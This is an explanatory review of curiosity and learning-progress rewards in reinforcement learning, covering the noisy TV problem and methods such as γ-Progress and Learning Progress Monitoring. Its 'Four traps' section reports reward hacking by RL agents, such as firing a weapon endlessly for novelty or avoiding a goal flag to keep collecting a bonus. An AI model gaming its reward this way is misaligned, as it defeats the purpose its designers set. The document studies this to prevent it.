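# Learning progress and boredom as safeguards against fixation in open-ended agents

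## Why do curious agents get stuck?

An open-ended agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that runs for a long time and chooses at least some of its own goals or activities. To choose, it needs an internal signal of which activities are worthwhile. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built many such signals, most of them rewards for encountering something new or surprising. These rewards have a well-known defect. They can keep an agent occupied with something from which it learns nothing. Fixation here means continuing to spend time on an activity that no longer yields, or never could yield, learning or task success. One proposed remedy is to reward improvement instead of novelty and treat the absence of improvement as boredom. Whether that works depends on how agents get stuck.

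### Rewards from the task and rewards from within

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. A rule called the policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse, as in a maze that gives a single point at the exit, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it finds a first reward by chance.

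The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and points are rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of that room once every few million.

An intrinsic reward is a reward that the agent computes from its own experience. Designers add it to whatever the task supplies, and Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual form:

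total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. If β is zero, the agent again has to find reward by chance, and when β is very large the task has little effect on what the agent does.

Many intrinsic rewards depend on a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe after an action. A good world model lets the agent plan by predicting outcomes instead of trying actions, and the agent can use the same model for many tasks. But if the model is poor, its errors compound over the steps of a plan. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) adds that random wandering is a very inefficient way to collect training data for the model. An intrinsic reward can therefore help the agent both reach a distant task reward and find experiences that improve its predictions.

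### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward gives the agent a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited a state. With 1/√n, the bonus for a state visited a hundred times is a tenth of the bonus for a state visited once. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent's uncertainty about what an action will do shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of times it has tried that action. The 1/√n bonus therefore shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty, and in small worlds it comes with a mathematical bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour.

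In large worlds the exact count is useless, because almost no state occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with an estimate. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen image, and compared the probability of the current image before training on it (p) with the probability afterwards (p′). If the model were merely counting, one more sighting would raise N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings of that image and n here stands for the total number of observations. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

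N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If seeing an image raises the probability that a model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03, the image gets a pseudo-count of about two, as if the agent had seen it twice before. This can happen even if the agent had never seen that exact image. An agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

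Counting visits still goes wrong when irrelevant detail makes every observation unique. Henaff and colleagues, in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), give the example of a household robot whose camera takes in a clock, trees moving outside the window and pictures on a television. Every state then looks new, so the bonus no longer distinguishes one place from another. They found that NovelD, a method that relies on counts within each episode, failed completely in the game environment MiniHack because the observations included a time counter. Pseudo-counts reduce the problem by treating similar states as related, but they then depend heavily on what the model treats as similar. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that this dependence is complete once there are more possible observations than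 the agent can ever encounter.

### Rewarding surprise

The other main novelty reward is prediction error, or surprise. In the version that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the world model predicts the next state, the agent acts, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and what the agent then observes. This reward is attractive because it doesn't require any state to recur, and because error tends to be high where the agent has little experience and to fall as it gains more. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a 2018 account for general readers, notes that a model cannot yet predict the details of new objects and newly found areas.

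Rewarding prediction error also worked, at least in games. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and three co-authors measured the error on learned features of the image instead of on raw pixels. They learned the features by training a network to guess which action the agent had taken between two successive observations, which favours aspects of the scene that the agent can affect. With no task reward, their agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with surprise as the only reward in 54 environments. An agent using the same kind of features outscored a random player in about three quarters of the Atari games, and a version using random features discovered 11 levels of Mario with heavier training. The team suspected that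 game design partly explained the results, since designers lay out games so that new sights and progress go together.

Inexperience is only one cause of prediction error. The model may also lack information it needs or be too simple for the pattern, its training may have failed to find the best fit, or the outcome may be random.

### The noisy TV

Researchers call the random case the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent comes across a screen of static. The agent cannot predict the next frame, so its prediction error stays high however long it watches. More generally, a noisy TV is any endless source of unpredictable observations that contain nothing to learn.

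A short identity shows why. Measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened; in base 2 the unit is the bit. (The squared error that many agents use is the same quantity, up to constants, for a model that assumes Gaussian noise of fixed size.) Then, on average,

expected surprise = information gain + aleatoric entropy

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, expected surprise is the sum of information gain and aleatoric entropy. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. It reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, so it fades as the agent learns. Aleatoric entropy is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works, so learning does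 not reduce it.

An agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning reward by flipping a coin it knows is fair. It assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each, so every flip carries exactly one bit of surprise, all of it aleatoric. After a thousand flips, the agent has collected a thousand bits of reward without learning anything.

Suppose an agent predicts the flips of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with even odds. Its model gives heads a probability of three quarters on the first flip, so the expected surprise is about 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is information about which coin it is, and 0.50 bits is randomness (one bit if the coin is fair and none if it is two-headed, averaged over the two). If the first flip comes up tails, the agent knows the coin is fair. Later flips give it no further information about the coin, but the expected surprise rises to one bit. If the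 coin is two-headed, a run of heads drives the expected surprise towards zero. Given one coin of each kind, an agent that seeks surprise will therefore settle on the fair one and keep flipping it after there is nothing left to learn about it.

The identity assumes a perfect learner, but actual world models are far from perfect, so what counts as noise depends partly on the agent. The numbers from a good random-number generator follow a fixed rule, but an agent that cannot discover the rule cannot predict them. Burda and colleagues likewise note that poor learning algorithms, limited models and hidden information can each produce errors that persist even in a world with no randomness.

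### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues found no clear case of the problem in their 54 environments, so they built one in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal and none for anything else. Agents with only the task reward did not find the goal in any trial, whereas agents with a surprise bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

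The television drastically slowed learning with both feature types, as the agents stayed to change channels. Given enough time, though, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. The experiment was small, using a single maze built to bring out the effect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) reports a similar result in a simple grid world, where one of the agent's actions filled about half of its next observation with random values. Without this action, a surprise-seeking agent visited more states than an agent with no curiosity, but adding the action sharply reduced the number of states it visited.

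The OpenAI team created a noise trap by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The game is almost deterministic, and the team had expected surprise to lead an agent from room to room. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, however, they used a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. An agent at the edge of a room could then not predict whether one more step would carry it across, and by the end of training the surprise-seeking agent was going back and forth between two rooms. In the comparison that Burda and colleagues published, it averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. The same bonus raised the average score on Venture, another hard game, from 0 to 1,712, so the harm depends on whether the environment contains a source of noise within the agent's reach.

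Their own remedy was random network distillation. A second network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent's predictor learns to reproduce them. The same observation always produces the same numbers, so prediction error should indicate only that an observation is unfamiliar. This agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. The noisy TV can still attract it, although OpenAI described the method as immune, because each new frame of static is itself an unfamiliar observation. In the noisy-TV test of *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noise as an agent that explored by pursuing a goal, though the noise lowered their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.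 Hou and colleagues still consider exploration that withstands noise an open problem.

### Four traps

The four main traps for an open-ended agent are noise, goals it cannot reach, activities it has already mastered, and easy novelty it can produce for itself. Some of these cases are reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Others only waste time. The difference matters because further training tends to remove behaviour that the reward does not support, whereas a better learner will find rewarded behaviour sooner and hold to it more firmly.

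An agent that fixates on unlearnable noise, such as static, is reward hacking if its reward is surprise or a novelty bonus that treats each frame as new. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) explain this through the value of information, which is the extra reward that an ideal agent could expect to earn later because of what it has observed so far. Exploring an empty part of a maze has such value because it narrows the search. Watching static produces large prediction errors but has no value of this kind. An agent that gets no reward for static may also linger in front of it, through chance or a poor policy, but it is then wasting time rather than reward hacking.

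Pursuing a goal that cannot be reached mostly wastes time. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two of the doors, so an agent that has spent three keys elsewhere can no longer get in, however well it plays from then on. Failing to get in earns no task reward, and after enough attempts the failure is neither new nor surprising, so the two novelty rewards no longer encourage the agent to keep trying. But an agent that selects goals by some other rule, such as preferring whatever it has not yet achieved, can return to the locked door forever. This is reward hacking only if the agent is rewarded for the attempts themselves.

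Bonuses based on counts or surprise don't trap an agent in an activity it has mastered, because they fade as the activity becomes familiar. Rewards that don't fade can trap it. A reward for accurate prediction, the reverse of surprise, can leave an agent facing a blank wall, which is easy to predict. Lidayan and colleagues found another example in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They added a reward for distance from the valley floor. It helped the car get further up the slopes early in training, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag at the top, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonus. This is reward hacking, whereas an agent that repeats a mastered activity without such a reward is only idling.

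Easy novelty that an agent makes for itself resembles noise but need not be random. A program that prints the whole numbers in order produces a new string at every step. A world model can soon predict each one, so surprise falls to zero, but an exact visit count still registers a new state every time. Other self-made novelty keeps surprise high too. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) took the surprise reward that had helped an agent get through Mario and tested it in randomly generated mazes, where the standard actions included firing a weapon. The agent learned to fire until its ammunition ran out, because each shot changed the picture in ways it could not predict.

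This is reward hacking, since the agent creates the evidence that its reward depends on. With no task reward in the maze, the curious agent scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, averaged over 30 runs, while an agent with no curiosity scored 191. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training, then declined as it learned to fire more persistently. When Savinov and colleagues removed the fire action, its coverage rose only to 87, compared with 217 for the agent without curiosity. Videos showed the curious agent staying close to the walls, and the researchers suggest that a small movement there is enough to change most of what it sees.

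## Does rewarding improvement in prediction keep agents away from noise?

An agent watching static makes large prediction errors that do not shrink. If the reward is the fall in error instead of the error itself, static should soon stop attracting the agent. Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding this learning progress, the rate at which prediction improves with experience, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the same year the surprise reward appeared.

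Schmidhuber's system adds a second network, the confidence module, to the world model. The confidence module learns to estimate how large the world model's error will be in each situation. After each step both networks train on the outcome, and the agent receives

reward = estimated error before training − estimated error after training

The reward is negative if the estimated error rises. When the agent watches static, the estimated error settles at the level of the noise, so the reward falls to zero. Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve.

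### Progress on a fair coin

The coin from the previous section shows how quickly such a reward fades. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, treating every bias from always tails to always heads as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Before the first flip that probability is one half, so the first flip carries one bit of surprise. If it lands heads, the probability of heads rises to two thirds, and the same flip scored with the updated model carries only 0.585 bits. The learning progress is the difference, 0.415 bits.

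After 100 flips with 50 heads, the learner again gives heads a probability of one half, and the next flip again carries one bit of surprise. But one more head now moves the probability only to 52/103, and the progress is about 0.014 bits. After any balanced run of n flips it is

progress = log₂((n + 4)/(n + 3)) ≈ 1.44/(n + 3)

so it falls roughly as 1/n. Over a thousand flips of a fair coin the learner collects about nine bits of progress, against about a thousand bits of surprise. The reward for flipping never quite reaches zero, but almost any activity with something to learn in it will soon be worth more.

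### Scoring a model on what it has just seen

The learner received the 0.415 bits for a change that made its predictions worse. The coin is fair, so the learner's first prediction of one half was exactly right, and the first flip moved it to two thirds, which is wrong. Its average surprise on a fresh flip rose from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, yet this is the largest reward it will ever get from a balanced record. The reward measured how far the model had moved towards a flip it had already seen, and a model can move this way whether the flips are random or follow a pattern.

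The coin learner escapes the noise because each flip changes its prediction less than the one before. Neural networks often train with a fixed step size, which removes this protection. Suppose a model predicts the brightness of one pixel of static and, after each frame, moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards what it saw. If the error was e, the error on the same frame after the update is (1 − α)e, so the progress is αe. This is the surprise reward multiplied by a constant, and on static it never fades. On a learnable pixel, e and the reward both go to zero, so the noise is more rewarding in the long run. If α is one, as in a memory that stores what it sees, progress equals surprise, and the agent is as drawn to a noisy TV as it would be if it were rewarded for surprise.

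In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) objected to scoring a model just before and just after a single experience. They pointed out that this method can only work for a slow learner and that chance fluctuations may dominate the result.

In a 2026 experiment by Bhaskara and Wang, an agent rewarded for the one-step fall in its prediction error learned less than an agent that moved at random. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and in the other half, cells show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable half was 2.94 for the one-step agent and 2.35 for the random agent. The surprise-seeking agent's error was 7.11, no better than an untrained model's. In the last 5,000 steps, the one-step agent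 spent 32% of its time in the learnable half, and the random agent spent 43%.

Random movement is a strong baseline in an open grid because nothing stops the agent from drifting into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a maze. Their one-step reward is also cruder than Schmidhuber's original, in which a slowly learning confidence module smooths the errors before the agent compares them. Still, the result matches the calculation, with one-step progress reducing the pull of noise considerably but not eliminating it.

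### Comparing older errors with recent ones

Averaging over many predictions reduces the effect of chance fluctuations, but it can make a change of activity look like progress. Suppose a robot's error is about 9 while it tries to grip an object and about 1 while it looks at a wall. If it measures progress by comparing its recent average error with its earlier average, it will register great progress whenever it turns from the object to the wall. Oudeyer and colleagues noticed that such a robot would learn to keep switching between activities.

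Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within one kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself. It stores all its experiences, which at first form a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of them, the robot splits it in two along one of its sensor or motor variables, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Progress in a region is

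progress = mean error 15 predictions ago − mean error now

where each mean covers about 25 errors, and only predictions made in that region count. The robot considers a set of possible actions and usually picks the one that it expects to lead to the most progress on the next step.

Because the two averages overlap, the comparison comes down to 15 older errors against 15 newer ones. On pure noise, the estimated progress averages zero and varies randomly by about a fifth as much as a single error does. A robot that always picks the region with the highest estimate will therefore sometimes pick a noisy one, because its newer errors happen to be smaller than its older ones. The robot will not stay long, since this chance difference disappears as new errors come in.

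Oudeyer and colleagues tested the system on a physical robot, placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. No one had programmed this order. But the robot received only a handful of sensor readings, and dividing the space of experience one variable at a time is much harder with camera images.

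### Several models, or one model and its past

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) made that objection to progress measures in general and looked for learnable situations without tracking errors over time. They trained five world models, each with different starting weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience, and rewarded the agent for the variance of their predictions, known as ensemble disagreement. The predictions differ in new places, where the models have had little training, and converge in familiar ones as the models become accurate. They should also converge on static, because each model should come to predict the average frame, even though that prediction is wrong for every frame. The variance of an average over n samples is proportional to 1/n, so disagreement about static should fade at the same rate as progress on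 the coin.

To check this, Pathak and colleagues used a test built from MNIST images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another image of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. Surprise stayed higher for the random transitions, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. An agent rewarded for disagreement also did better than one rewarded for surprise in a maze with a television. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

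Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, returned to learning progress. Earlier work had compared the current network with the network as it stood a fixed number of updates ago. If that number is small, the two networks are so alike that the agent may give up on something that is learnable but slow. If it is large, the agent must keep every network in between, and Kim and colleagues found more than three impractical. Their method, γ-Progress, keeps just one old network and lets it drift slowly after the new one:

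reward = error of old model − error of new model

old model ← γ × old model + (1 − γ) × new model

With γ set to 0.9995, each update moves the old network's weights 1/2,000 of the way towards the new network's. Both networks predict each observation before either trains on it, so memorising it earns no reward. An odd frame of static raises both networks' errors by almost the same amount, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

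The simulated agent in their tests stands in the middle of a room and can only turn its head. Moving spheres occupy the four quarters of the room, and the agent can see activity in at most one quarter at a time. In the harsher of two set-ups, three quarters contain randomly moving spheres, and the fourth contains lifelike behaviour, such as a chase or a game of peekaboo. The team ran eight versions, each with a different lifelike behaviour, and counted an agent as fixated on noise if it favoured the random spheres clearly more than an agent turning at random did. Surprise led to fixation in all eight versions, disagreement in seven, random network distillation in four and γ-Progress in none.

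Comparing the current network with the one from one update earlier did not cause fixation either. But in another set-up, which mixed still, periodic, random and lifelike motion, it left the agent indifferent in seven of eight versions because the two networks were too similar for the reward to be informative. In the noisy room, the final performance of γ-Progress, measured as the inverse of the world model's error, averaged 13.8 times that of random turning. The one-update comparison averaged 2.5 times, and surprise and disagreement both performed worse than random turning.

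These differences are large, but the tests were favorable in some respects. The agent received the exact positions of the spheres in view instead of images, and the designers gave the world model information about which spheres influenced each other. The published performance curves show the best five of ten runs. The disagreement method also used only three models, while Pathak and colleagues used five. According to Kim and colleagues, these models never converged on a common average for the random motion, so they never reached the agreement that should have ended the agent's interest.

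### Learning Progress Monitoring

The most recent method in this line is Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They took the idea from a study of how people choose what to explore. The method records only how large the old world model's errors were, whereas γ-Progress keeps a copy of the old model itself.

It uses two networks. The dynamics model is an ordinary world model, and its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between prediction and observation. The error model takes the current observation and action and outputs a single number, the logarithmic error that the previous version of the dynamics model would be expected to make. The reward is

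reward = expected error of previous version − actual error of current version

The agent then runs through this loop:

1. It takes an action and observes the result.
2. It computes the current dynamics model's error on that result.
3. It stores the transition in a large buffer, and stores the situation, the action and the error in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments and 128 in the Atari ones.
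4. It computes the reward (zero while the queue is still filling up), adds it to any task reward and updates its policy.
5. Every N steps, it trains the dynamics model on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

The errors in the queue were recorded before the latest update of the dynamics model, so the newly trained error model estimates the errors of the previous version. This is exactly true only if the queue holds no more than one cycle's worth of errors. In the MNIST experiment, both networks trained at every step while the queue held 100 entries, so the error model must have averaged over several recent versions.

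Suppose the logarithmic error on static is about 2. The error model learns to predict 2, the dynamics model's error stays at about 2, and the reward averages zero. If training lowers the error in a corridor from 2 to 1.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 there until the error model learns to predict the lower error. As with γ-Progress, the agent measures the error before training on the observation, so it gets no reward for memorising static.

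Three other properties follow from the formula. First, chance variation between frames affects the reward, because the agent compares its error on each frame with an expected error and not with an older network's error on the same frame. A frame of static that happens to lie close to the average brings a positive reward, and an unusual frame brings a negative one. This evens out over many frames, but the policy has to learn from a noisier signal. Second, first contact with an unfamiliar place can bring a negative reward, because the current error is high there while the error model has trained only on recent, more familiar situations. The positive reward comes later, once the dynamics model has improved. Third, the logarithm makes every halving of the error worth the same, so halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

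### Is the reward "monotone"?

Hou and colleagues also offer a proof that connects their reward with information gain. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one observation to the next. For a data set D, they then prove that

reward ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant that grows with the amount of data. They also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and on this basis they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain.

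A monotone reward should always increase with information gain. A lower bound does not establish that this reward does, and in fact it does not. For example, an agent might consider four explanations of its world equally likely, with everything measured in bits and c set to one. If it collects data that are eight times as probable under one explanation as under each of the other three, the information gain is 0.72 bits and the reward, by the theorem's definition, is 2.25. If the data instead fit three of the explanations equally well and are about a million times less probable under the fourth, the information gain is only 0.42 bits, but the reward is 5, more than twice as high.

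The bound also guarantees that an agent that learns something receives at least a certain reward, but ruling out fixation on the noisy TV would require a limit on the reward for an agent that learns very little. The result about zero information gain does not provide that limit, because each new frame of static changes the agent's beliefs slightly, so the gain is never exactly zero.

Moreover, the theorem and the algorithm use slightly different rewards. The theorem scores the new model on the same data it has just fitted, which is what made the first flip of a fair coin look like progress. The algorithm scores the new model on a new observation, and its resistance to memorised noise comes from this feature, which the proof leaves out. The expected earlier error also differs. In the theorem, it is an average over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand, whereas the algorithm's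 error model learns an average over recent observations, for one or a few actual past models.

Hou and colleagues also try to show, with a further theorem, that the error model is necessary. They argue that if the agent compared the new model with a single earlier model instead of an average, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. Their proof needs an earlier model that fits the data better than the new one, but no such model exists if the new model is the one that fits the data best, as they recommend. The case for the error model therefore rests on the computation it saves by avoiding a second large network, and on how well the method performs.

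### Subtracting the noise

Among the rivals in their experiments, one attacks the noise directly. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the world model a second output, an estimate of how much the next observation will vary at random. The reward is what is left of the error after subtracting this estimate:

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

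The weight η is usually one. The model learns both outputs by minimising squared error / (2 × predicted variance) + ½ log(predicted variance). Predicting a high variance makes an error count for less in the first term, but the second term penalises high variance, so the model does not predict it everywhere. When the agent watches static, the loss is lowest if the predicted variance equals the average squared error, and the reward then averages zero.

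But the same choice is also best wherever the model is currently making errors, including places where it could still learn. If the variance estimate adapts faster than the prediction, the model treats a learnable pattern as noise, and if it adapts more slowly, the agent finds noise interesting for a while. In simple grid worlds with four or six rooms, agents using this method explored about as much as surprise-seeking agents when there was no noise, and they were the only ones to explore much when one of the actions produced noise.

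The comparison also includes two bonuses based on distance between observations. EDT (episodic novelty through temporal distance) rewards the agent for observations that seem many steps away from everything it has seen in the current episode. EME uses a learned measure of how different two successive states are. Neither is designed to distinguish learnable change from random change. Hou and colleagues did not test another progress reward, such as γ-Progress, so their results don't show whether the error model improves on a slowly updated copy.

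### What happened in the tests

Hou and colleagues used a version of the MNIST test in which an image of a 0 always leads to the same image. Learning Progress Monitoring gave similar rewards for these fixed transitions and for the random ones from the start, and both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. When estimated noise was subtracted instead, this took about 400 steps, and the random transitions earned the higher reward until then. EDT gave the random transitions the higher reward throughout. Because no agent makes choices in this test, it shows how long a noisy transition would look attractive but not how an agent would behave in the meantime.

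Agents explored a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, with no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed changing static. In another, doing nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the static and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs.

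The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which method explored most in the maze without noise. In the text, Learning Progress Monitoring ranks first in all three versions of the maze, with an overall average of 1,347.6 places visited, but in the caption, EDT ranks first without noise, with 1,276.1. The overall average supports the caption, because it implies that Learning Progress Monitoring visited about 1,269 places in the noise-free maze, slightly fewer than EDT. It also implies that Learning Progress Monitoring explored more with noise than without, which is hard to explain except by large differences between runs.

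The trade-off is clearer in a continuous-control version of Mountain Car, where Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and produced random observations. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) | Relative loss (%) |
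|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Surprise on learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but four other methods explored more without noise. In the noisy version, it beat disagreement by six percentage points, but the spread of its own results was nearly 15, so with five runs each, the order of the top two is uncertain. Noise subtraction's poor result is also suspicious. Even without noise, it visited only a third of the cells, while surprise on learned features visited nine tenths. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found noise subtraction, their own method, about equal to surprise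 in noise-free grid worlds. Either it suits this task badly or it needed more tuning.

Hou and colleagues also tested Atari games, which have a task reward. They added two idle actions that showed random photographs in the noisy version. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score with noise. In a small grid world where stepping into lava is fatal, Learning Progress Monitoring did about as well as surprise on learned features, and both did much better than the other methods.

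In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring earned a meaningful task reward within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took between 40 and 50 million. The intrinsic reward fell as the agent finished exploring the area it knew, then jumped at around 20 million steps, when it entered a new one. Whatever penalty the formula imposes on first contact with unfamiliar areas did not keep the agent from moving on. This is encouraging because most intrinsic rewards achieve nothing in this game, but it is only one game, and Hou and colleagues did not add noise to it.

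### Predicting what will remain unlearned

Bhaskara and Wang did not include Learning Progress Monitoring in their 2026 grid test, but the reward that they propose there, Curiosity-Critic, is close to its mirror image:

reward = current error − error expected to remain after training

The reward comes from adding up improvement in prediction over the agent's whole history. Each training step slightly changes the model's error on every transition the agent has visited. When these changes are summed over all of training, the intermediate errors cancel, and each visit contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error on the same transition at the end. The final error isn't available in advance, so a small network called the critic learns to predict it, using the error left after each training step as its target.

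Learning Progress Monitoring rewards the agent once its error has fallen below the old level. The critic's version rewards it beforehand, for error that is still above the predicted final level, so an unfamiliar but learnable place is attractive on the first visit. It also requires the agent to recognise noise early. This turned out to be easier than learning what each cell will show, because the critic only has to learn how hard the cell is to predict. Its estimate for the noisy half came within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

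The agent with the critic ended with an error of 1.86 on the learnable half, compared with 2.35 for random movement and 2.94 for one-step progress. It spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in that half, while an agent told the true noise level spent 95% there and reached an error of 1.74. Memorisation may again explain part of the remaining gap. The critic learns from errors measured just after the model has trained on the same observation. On static, these errors are slightly too low, which leaves a small reward for noise. Nobody has yet compared Curiosity-Critic, γ-Progress and Learning Progress Monitoring in the same environment, and Curiosity-Critic has so far run only in this small grid.

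## Does tracking competence keep agents off impossible goals?

An agent can predict an activity well and still be unable to do it, so progress in prediction does not show which goals it can achieve. An agent that prefers goals it has not yet achieved can therefore keep returning to an impossible one, such as the locked last room in Montezuma's Revenge.

Many open-ended agents learn by practising goals. An agent chooses a goal, such as moving a cube to a certain spot, spends an episode trying to reach it, and then chooses another. Its policy receives the goal along with the observation, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. The agent can track its own success to decide which goals are worth practising.

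### Two windows of attempts

Competence progress is the change in an agent's success rate on a goal over recent attempts. The simplest estimate compares two windows of n attempts each:

competence progress = success rate over the last n attempts − success rate over the n attempts before those

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts and then in 11 of the next 20, its learning progress is 0.35. Absolute learning progress is the size of the change in competence, whether it rose or fell. Progress is zero on goals the agent always reaches and on goals it never reaches, so a preference for progress steers it away from both.

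The success rate alone is a worse guide than learning progress. Many training schemes favour tasks of intermediate difficulty, assuming that an agent learns most from what it sometimes gets right. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) object that intermediate difficulty does not guarantee progress, because competence can stop improving at an intermediate level. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) give an example from the video game Minecraft, where jungle planks are found only in jungles. An agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time can never succeed more than 20% of the time, however well it has learned the task.

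Intermediate difficulty is still a common criterion for choosing problems to train language models on. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Actor-Curator* (2026) both choose problems by how far the rewards for the model's attempts typically differ from their average, measured in standard deviations. When answers are either right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, this equals 2√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at a success rate of 50%. Guessing the result of a coin flip would therefore look like ideal practice.

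### Goals outside a robot's reach

SAGG-RIAC, an early system that used competence progress to choose goals, adapts the region-splitting method of Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity to divide the space of goals instead of the space of situations and actions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, tested it on a simulated arm with 15 joints. Each goal was a position for the hand. Competence was the remaining distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, with a minus sign, so it ran from −1 to 0. The robot measured how much average competence in each region had changed between the older and newer halves of its recent attempts. It picked 70% of its goals from regions chosen with probability proportional to the size of this change, 20% at random, and 10% near the goal on which it had done worst in a promising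 region.

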